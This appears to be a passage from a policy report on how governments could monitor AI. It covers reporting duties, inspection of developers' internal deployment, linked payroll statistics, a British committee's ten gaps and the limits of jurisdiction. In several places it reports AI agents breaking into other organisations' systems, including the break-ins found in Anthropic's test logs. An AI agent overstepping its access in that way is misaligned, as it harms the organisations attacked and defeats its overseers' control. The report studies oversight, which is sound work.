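With a broader definition, a duty to notify within three days would have brought OpenAI's notice about the Medicare portal forward by at least a week and perhaps by more than a month. It would not have helped OpenAI detect the activity sooner. The proposed duties on security controls and independent evaluation are more relevant to that delay. Australia can impose these duties on companies that want to do business there, but an agent can reach an Australian website even if its developer has no Australian customers.

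### Compulsory data from outside AI law

Some useful information about AI comes from laws unrelated to AI safety. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a description of its business, finances and main risks, called a Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and investors can sue if the filing is materially false. Anthropic filed one in October 2026, according to a photo caption in Hoefer's article. Audited accounts can replace some of the press reports and projections that outsiders use to estimate a developer's revenue and spending on computing.

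Securities law requires listed companies to disclose what matters to investors, which is often different from what matters to victims. A false tip to a police force costs a large company almost nothing, so the company need not include it in its accounts. Listed companies must also report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, but this rule covers only threats to their own systems and data. If an AI agent breaks into another company's network, the company that was attacked is more likely to have to report it than the one that built the agent.

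Energy statistics could improve estimates of data centre capacity. The US Energy Information Administration, which can require companies to answer its surveys, has started surveying data centres' energy use, beginning with pilot studies. Epoch AI can estimate how much electricity a building could draw by counting its cooling fans, but the operator's meter records how much it actually draws. With measured figures, statisticians could check Epoch's method on many sites and find out how heavily companies use the capacity they build. Neither meter readings nor satellite images would show who was using the chips or for what.

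New York's experience with layoff notices suggests that requiring companies to report may reveal little. Large employers in the state must give advance notice of mass layoffs. In March 2025 the state added a question to the form, asking whether technological innovation or automation was a reason for the job losses. If an employer answers yes, the state asks it to name the technology, such as AI. By early 2026, no company was reported to have answered yes.

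Taken literally, the result would mean that AI had not contributed to any mass layoff in New York. That is possible but hard to reconcile with the surveys. The Census Bureau's working paper found that AI had reduced employment at 2% of American firms, and 6% of the business owners using AI in the Goldman Sachs survey said they had cut jobs because of it. These surveys cover different firms, and many of the cuts were probably too small to need a notice. Still, some owners reported AI-related job cuts in a survey, while no large employer had reported any on the official form.

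Employers have several reasons to leave the box empty. A layoff usually has more than one cause, and a manager can truthfully name weak sales as the main one. The notices are public, so ticking the box invites bad publicity, and the state has no easy way to prove that an employer gave the wrong reason. A firm that uses AI to avoid replacing people who leave does not have to file a notice. The state might learn more by asking about something an inspector could check, such as whether software now does any of the dismissed staff's tasks.

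## Which gaps only a national government can fill

New York's layoff form shows that a legal duty to report does not by itself fill a gap. A government has to ask for something that somebody knows, and it needs a way to check the answer. Some gaps don't need a government at all. Three questions help to sort them:

1. Who holds the missing information, and would they share it voluntarily?
2. Does getting it take a power that only public authorities have? These powers include legal compulsion, inspection, protected secrecy, linking tax and payroll records, customs data and intelligence gathering.
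3. Could somebody other than a national government do it, such as a US state, the European Union, an insurer, an investor, or a customer who writes disclosure into a contract?

Only a national government can fill a gap if those who hold the relevant information won't share enough of it, filling the gap requires a public power, and no other body has that power. This test is strict because a US state or the EU can often compel a company just as well.

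### Verdicts on nine gaps

| Gap | Who holds the information | Power needed | Who else could do it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs in progress and their compute | Developers, cloud companies | Compulsion | The EU, which already does; a US state | A public authority, not necessarily national |
| Internal deployment | Developers | Compulsion, inspection | A US state, for developers based there | A public authority; national for full coverage |
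| Near misses | Developers | Compulsion, legal protection | A US state or the EU, for the reports | National for nationwide legal protection |
| Model access before release | Developers | Compulsion, secrecy | The EU, for most tests | National for tests that need state secrets |
| Computing customers and chip locations | Cloud companies, chip makers, customs services | Compulsion, customs data | A US state or the EU, for customers | National for chips that cross borders |
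| Effects on individual workers | Workers, employers, tax authorities | Linked payroll and tax records | Nobody, except in part | National |
| Foreign developers' secret work | Foreign companies and governments | Intelligence | Nobody | National, but only in part |
| Use of open-weight models | Cloud companies in part; otherwise scattered users | Compulsion, surveys | Nobody, except in part | No single government |
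| Long-term funding | Not applicable | None | Foundations, universities, the OECD | Others can do it |

In 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute suggested that governments could also get information about training runs from cloud companies. These companies would require customers to document the models they train, and would report how much computing the customers use. Officials could then compare the cloud company's account with the developer's. This would work for OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their computing, but not for a developer that trains in its own data centres.

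California could require developers to report near misses, but it could not stop a federal regulator or a court in another state from using the reports. Only Congress could protect the reports nationwide. An insurer could make reporting a condition of coverage and would learn from comparing its clients. But it would have little reason to tell the public what it learned, and a rich developer could go without insurance.

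Developers have a mixed record of sharing models before release. In *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* (May 2024), British MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee were concerned by suggestions that the country's new AI institute could not test some developers' models, despite an agreement at the Bletchley Park summit. They asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access. The European Commission can now demand access, so most tests don't require a national government. Tests of whether a model could help someone make a weapon are an exception, because judging whether its advice on a pathogen would work may require knowledge that national governments keep secret and rarely share.

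Checking shipments of chips requires a customs service. US states have none, and the EU sets common customs rules but leaves inspections to its member states. Even a customs service may lose track of a chip once it has entered another country.

Intelligence agencies may learn about a foreign developer's unreleased model by intercepting messages or recruiting an employee, which no private monitor can lawfully do. The Ada Lovelace Institute hoped that better knowledge of other countries' progress would discourage needless races. But intelligence reports could also encourage them. Agencies seldom publish their evidence, so outsiders could not correct a mistaken report that a rival was far ahead.

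Stein and colleagues point out that open-weight models are hard to track when people run them on their own hardware, because information about their use is spread among many small users and no government can collect it all. If a business runs such a model on rented servers, the cloud company still processes the requests and could count them.

A foundation could provide long-term funding through an endowment. A government can protect a monitor by law, and AI Watch and President Biden's reporting order both ended because they lacked that protection.

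### Internal deployment, worked through

Only the developer knows which finished models its staff use, how many agents run on them and what those agents may change. Developers share some of this when it suits them. For example, Anthropic let METR see internal data but redacted METR's public report. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, raised the redactions with Britain's prime minister on 30 November, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Voluntary sharing also varies between companies and can end at any time.

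To monitor internal use, an authority would need the same figures from every developer at fixed intervals. They could include:

- the number of finished models that only staff can use
- those models' scores on a common set of tests
- the number of agents running on them
- the systems that agents can change without a person's approval

The scores alone would be valuable. When METR included unreleased models, its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was higher than the company's own, and a quarterly table would let officials see whether a similar gap was opening at other developers.

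The authority would also have to check the figures, and reading a small sample of logs would not be enough. An inspector who read 1,000 test runs chosen at random from those Anthropic searched in July would have had about a 4% chance of picking any of the six with break-ins. Inspectors would therefore need to search all the logs with software and question the staff who run the agents. Outside evaluators can do this only while the company agrees, but an official with a right of inspection can return the next year without the company's agreement.

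California could do nearly all of this. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have their headquarters there, and the state already requires summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. Its legislature could add the figures and a right of inspection. However, a developer based in another state could contest California's right to inspect it, and a developer in California could move to avoid inspection. The EU is in a weaker position because its law applies to models on the EU market.

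Private substitutes would be less effective. Insurers and investors could ask about internal use before offering cover or funding, but they would normally keep the answers confidential, and investors may profit if the company moves quickly. A government department could demand the information when it buys a model, but the supplier could decline the contract.

Monitoring internal deployment therefore requires a public authority with power over the developer, which in the United States could be a state government. A federal law, however, would cover every American developer on the same terms, and federal inspectors could compare their findings with intelligence about foreign developers. Compulsion would be less necessary if companies gave evaluators permanent access and the freedom to publish, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has yet offered this.

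### Effects on workers, worked through

Nobody holds all the information about how AI affects individual workers. Workers know whether they use it, employers know whom they dismissed, and tax authorities know what people earned before and afterwards. Many workers would answer a survey about their AI use, but nobody outside government could link their answers to years of pay records without its help.

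A national statistical office could do it in four steps:

1. It asks a representative sample of workers how they use AI.
2. It matches the answers to payroll and tax records, then removes the names.
3. It follows each person's job, hours and pay for several years.
4. It compares people who use AI with similar people who don't.

For the 1,000 translators in the earlier example, linked records could show a pattern like this one, in which the figures are invented:

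| | Used AI | Did not use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Translators | 400 | 600 |
| Lost their jobs | 20 | 80 |
| Share who lost their jobs | 5% | 13% |

AI appears to have protected the translators who used it. But they may have been more experienced to begin with, so statisticians would compare translators of similar age and past earnings. Employers may also have needed fewer translators because the AI users produced more. In that case, the other 80 would have lost their jobs because their colleagues used AI. To test this, statisticians would check whether non-users lost their jobs more often at firms with many AI users than at firms with few. They could do this only if the records also linked each worker to an employer.

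The study would need about 2,200 users and 2,200 non-users to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 5% and a 7% rate of job loss at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Covering 20 occupations separately would take about 88,000 people.

Statisticians can do this work without AI companies handing over conversations. They can ask people about their AI use or invite them to donate their chat records, which Stein and colleagues suggest as one way to respect privacy. A cheaper option from the same paper is for companies to report total use by industry and region, though statisticians could not match those totals to individual workers.

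The clearest gap that only a national government can fill is linking what workers say about AI to records of their jobs and pay. American states hold wage records because they run unemployment insurance, but each state's records omit workers once they move away. A payroll company has detailed records only of its clients' staff. The US Census Bureau already joins the states' wage records to data on employers, so it mainly lacks an answer from each worker about AI. Danish researchers have matched workers' survey answers about chatbots to official job and pay records. Outside researchers can therefore do the analysis, but they need a national government to supply the records.

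### Joining records of models, uses and harms

Stein and colleagues propose a similar kind of linking for AI products. Several companies may stand between a model and its users. For example, Microsoft runs a model from the French developer Mistral on its servers, and other businesses build products with that model. The company that runs the model can count requests by industry or region. The business that built the product knows what the requests are for. Reports of harm come from users, victims or regulators.

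Test results and usage figures are more useful together. Suppose recruiters' software screens 10 million job applications a month, three-quarters of them with the same model, and a test finds that this model wrongly marks down 2% of applicants because of their names. It would take both records to estimate that about 150,000 applications a month are marked down unfairly, and to see that an applicant rejected by one employer for this reason could expect the same from most others.

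The paper suggests that governments start with modest requests, including figures on the number of users, use by industry, how often a model is unavailable, and how far products let a model use tools such as a web browser. The figures on tool use would help officials judge how independently AI systems can act. Officials could use the breakdown by industry to see whether hospitals or banks had come to depend on one supplier, but competitors could also use it to find customers.

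Governments could request this information or require it. Britain's Office for National Statistics receives combined data from payment companies, and the paper suggests a similar arrangement for AI. Voluntary requests are flexible, but the companies with the best government relations may provide the most data, which would bias the results. The Digital Economy Act 2017 also lets the office compel businesses to answer surveys, so Britain could probably collect some of the data on AI use without a new AI law.

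The proposal is based on practices in other industries and has not itself been tested. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration combines doctors' reports with evidence on whole populations, and can add a warning to a drug or withdraw it. Stein and colleagues also report that accident investigations have sharply reduced transport deaths, but only in high-income countries. Combining the data is therefore unlikely to prevent much harm unless someone has the money and authority to act on it.

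### Are the government's powers unique?

Of the nine gaps, only monitoring the effects on workers clearly needs a national government for most of the work. Five others need one for part of the work, such as customs checks or legal protection. The Ada Lovelace Institute wrote in 2023 that government has "unique powers to access direct, continuous and high-value information". It was right about compulsion, since no non-profit can order a developer to hand over its logs. But it was comparing the British government with private companies, so its claim does not show that the power has to be national.

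The Institute also expected companies to trust government with commercial secrets. That advantage sets government apart less now, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have all shown METR their internal models without a law requiring it.

The Institute also argued that an elected government has a better claim than a company to judge which information about AI is too dangerous to publish and what regulators need to know. This argument applies even where METR or an insurer could collect the same facts. An evaluator can report that a risk is high, but it has no public mandate to decide how much risk to accept.

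Which gaps only a national government can fill also depends on a country's constitution. Britain has left the EU and has no equivalent of California, which has its own AI law, so only its national government could realistically do several tasks that a state could do in America.

### The British committee's ten gaps

On 18 November 2026, Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. The inquiry began on 13 October with former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, followed by representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then the AI Security Institute, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

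Four of the ten gaps are mainly about information:

- **Access to models.** The AI Security Institute has no legal right to test a model. The committee wants evaluators to have meaningful access to high-risk systems.
- **Verification.** Companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them. A regulator would be able to require independent checks.
- **Internal deployment.** Controls on training, testing and internal use are too weak. The new safeguards would apply while a company is developing a system as well as after release.
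- **Incident reporting.** Developers have no general duty to report incidents. The committee wants one that includes near misses.

The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that the committee wants the bill in the next parliamentary session. The bill would create a regulator separate from the institute, with powers to pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service. This separation would let the institute remain a research partner to the companies, but the regulator might then depend on another body's tests.

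Former employees told MPs that contracts and financial pressure can discourage staff from raising concerns. The committee therefore recommended protected channels for whistleblowers, who may know about an internal problem before any inspector does.

Other MPs had already raised similar concerns. On 4 September, science committee chair Chi Onwurah asked the AI minister, in the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), what reporting duties applied to incidents like the Hugging Face breach and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Ten days later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for a new law. It warned that regulators have no power to test AI systems before release, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

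The government came closest to replying on 30 November, when the prime minister, Andy Burnham, appeared before a committee that includes Byrne. He set out four principles: human control at every level, openness about risks and rapid reporting of incidents, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. Byrne said they echoed much of his committee's report. Burnham also released a letter in which the AI Security Institute said it believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though it stressed its uncertainty.

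Openness and independent checks match two of the committee's main demands, but when Burnham listed the principles, he did not say who would enforce them or what penalty a company would face. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announces a Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and reports that he asked companies to be transparent, with the institute helping to evaluate their models. Because this is a request, the institute still depends on the companies' consent, which is the weakness the MPs identified. Governments normally have two months to answer a select committee, so a formal reply would be due in mid-January 2027.

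Burnham also gave an example of what a government can learn from victims. He said public bodies and businesses had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. Many of these victims would probably not have told a journalist. However, he gave no totals, and some of the increase could reflect greater willingness to report attacks or to blame AI for them.

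### Objections to government monitoring

Small companies can least afford the cost of reporting. OpenAI supports compulsory safety rules for the largest developers, but TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* points out that expensive tests can also strengthen companies rich enough to pay for them. Suppose reporting takes 20 staff at $500,000 a year each. That $10 million is about 2% of Epoch AI's estimate of what Grok 4 cost to train, but it could ruin a start-up. Thresholds based on compute or revenue spare small firms but leave officials with less information about developers just below the threshold.

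Companies also fear that trade secrets will leak, and government computers are not especially secure. In late November a cyberattack forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline, and Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Officials can reduce the risk by collecting less. Inspectors can test a model on the developer's computers without copying its weights, and statisticians can ask for totals instead of lists of customers. Stein and colleagues warn, however, that where governments promised full confidentiality in other industries, commercial interests sometimes conflicted with public safety.

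Lawyers can use a candid report against the company that wrote it, and American aviation offers a partial solution. Federal law bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, but victims can still sue and seek the underlying facts elsewhere. A similar rule for AI could protect the analysis a company promptly writes after a failure without protecting the logs that show what happened. The rule would need limits so that a careless developer could not hide evidence by attaching it to a report.

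Politicians can interfere with official figures. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after it published weak job figures. The executive order that renamed AI also changed the Census Bureau's survey and made its trend harder to read. A law can set publication dates and give statisticians independence from ministers, as Britain's does. Keeping private monitors running also helps, because a government could less easily hide a trend that Epoch AI or a university could measure separately.

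Governments may lack the expertise to understand the information they collect. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, warn that a single regulator might not know enough about fields as different as healthcare and legal services. Experts on frontier models are even scarcer, and many have ties to developers. In her letter, Onwurah objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public research funder, while taking a lobbying role at Anthropic. Higher pay and stricter rules on conflicts of interest would help. Governments can also hire outside analysts, but the same few organisations may then advise both governments and developers.

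Several regulators may demand the same information. If an AI agent disrupted a hospital's records, the hospital or its suppliers might have to answer questions from health, privacy, cybersecurity and AI authorities. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested a central body that deals directly with the developers of general-purpose models and shares what it learns with the regulators of particular industries. This division of work is more practical than having one body do everything, because a health regulator still needs to judge how a failure affects patients. It works only if the authorities agree on one form and the law lets them share the answers.

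### Where a government's power stops

The Commons committee acknowledges that American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models outside British jurisdiction. A government's influence over a developer depends on where the company operates, where it sells its products and where its systems cause harm. The table compares three governments.

| Task | Washington | London | Nairobi |
|---|---|---|---|
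| Inspect an American developer's internal models | Congress could authorise it | Needs consent, except for work in Britain | Needs consent |
| Test a model before local release | Could make it a condition of sale | Could do the same, but might get models later | Could do the same, but a developer might skip the market |
| Learn about attacks on local organisations | Can require victims to report | Can require victims to report | Can require victims to report |
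| Discover a Chinese developer's secret work | Intelligence | Intelligence, including from allies | Few means |

Britain is better placed than most countries because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where a British inspector could question staff and demand records. The inspector could not do the same at Anthropic's offices in San Francisco. The committee's proposed power to pause training would work for a run in Britain but would be hard to enforce against one in Texas. A power to prohibit release would affect more companies, since any company that sells in Britain could lose sales there.

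A government's threat to block AI models it has not inspected is less likely to work if the country fears losing access to them. A developer that faced a demanding British test could release its model elsewhere first, leaving British businesses to wait for it. Access can also depend on the US government. In July 2026, MPs warned in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* that American restrictions on some AI models showed the risk of relying on allies for important technology.

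Controls on sale do little about open-weight models. The committee says that Chinese developers are releasing more of these models, and that they will probably spread through the British economy because of their low price. Once a model is online, anyone can copy it, and the British government cannot recall the copies. The US government has the same problem. Its institute could test DeepSeek's models because their weights were public, but it cannot demand to see the next version before release, whereas the Chinese government can.

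Britain has paid for expertise in testing AI but cannot compel most of the companies it wants to test. The United States could compel them, but it spends far less on people who would know what to ask for. WSOC-TV reports that the American testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's.

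Kenya was a founding member of the network of national AI institutes, so it can help set testing methods, but membership gives it no right to access a developer's unreleased model. Its best options probably start with domestic measures, such as requiring banks and mobile money companies to report attacks by AI agents, wherever the developer is based, and asking for safety evidence whenever the government buys an AI product. It could also act with its neighbours, much as EU members do, since a developer would find a whole region harder to ignore than one country. Burnham has offered other countries the British institute's expertise. This could save Kenya the cost of building every test itself, but Kenya would then be relying on another government's judgement.

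Governments could agree to inspect the companies within their reach and share the results. Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at a summit in November 2027, and the institute plans to publish proposed standards before then. The Commons committee asked ministers to set objectives within three months for model access, safety assessments, incident reporting and high-risk releases. It also said that seeking a treaty must not delay a British law.

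The United States and China would be the most important signatories to a compact, because their governments have legal power over most frontier developers. Trump has dismissed international guardrails, writing in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Without the United States, a compact could still help other countries share tests and warnings, but its members would need American developers' consent to inspect them.
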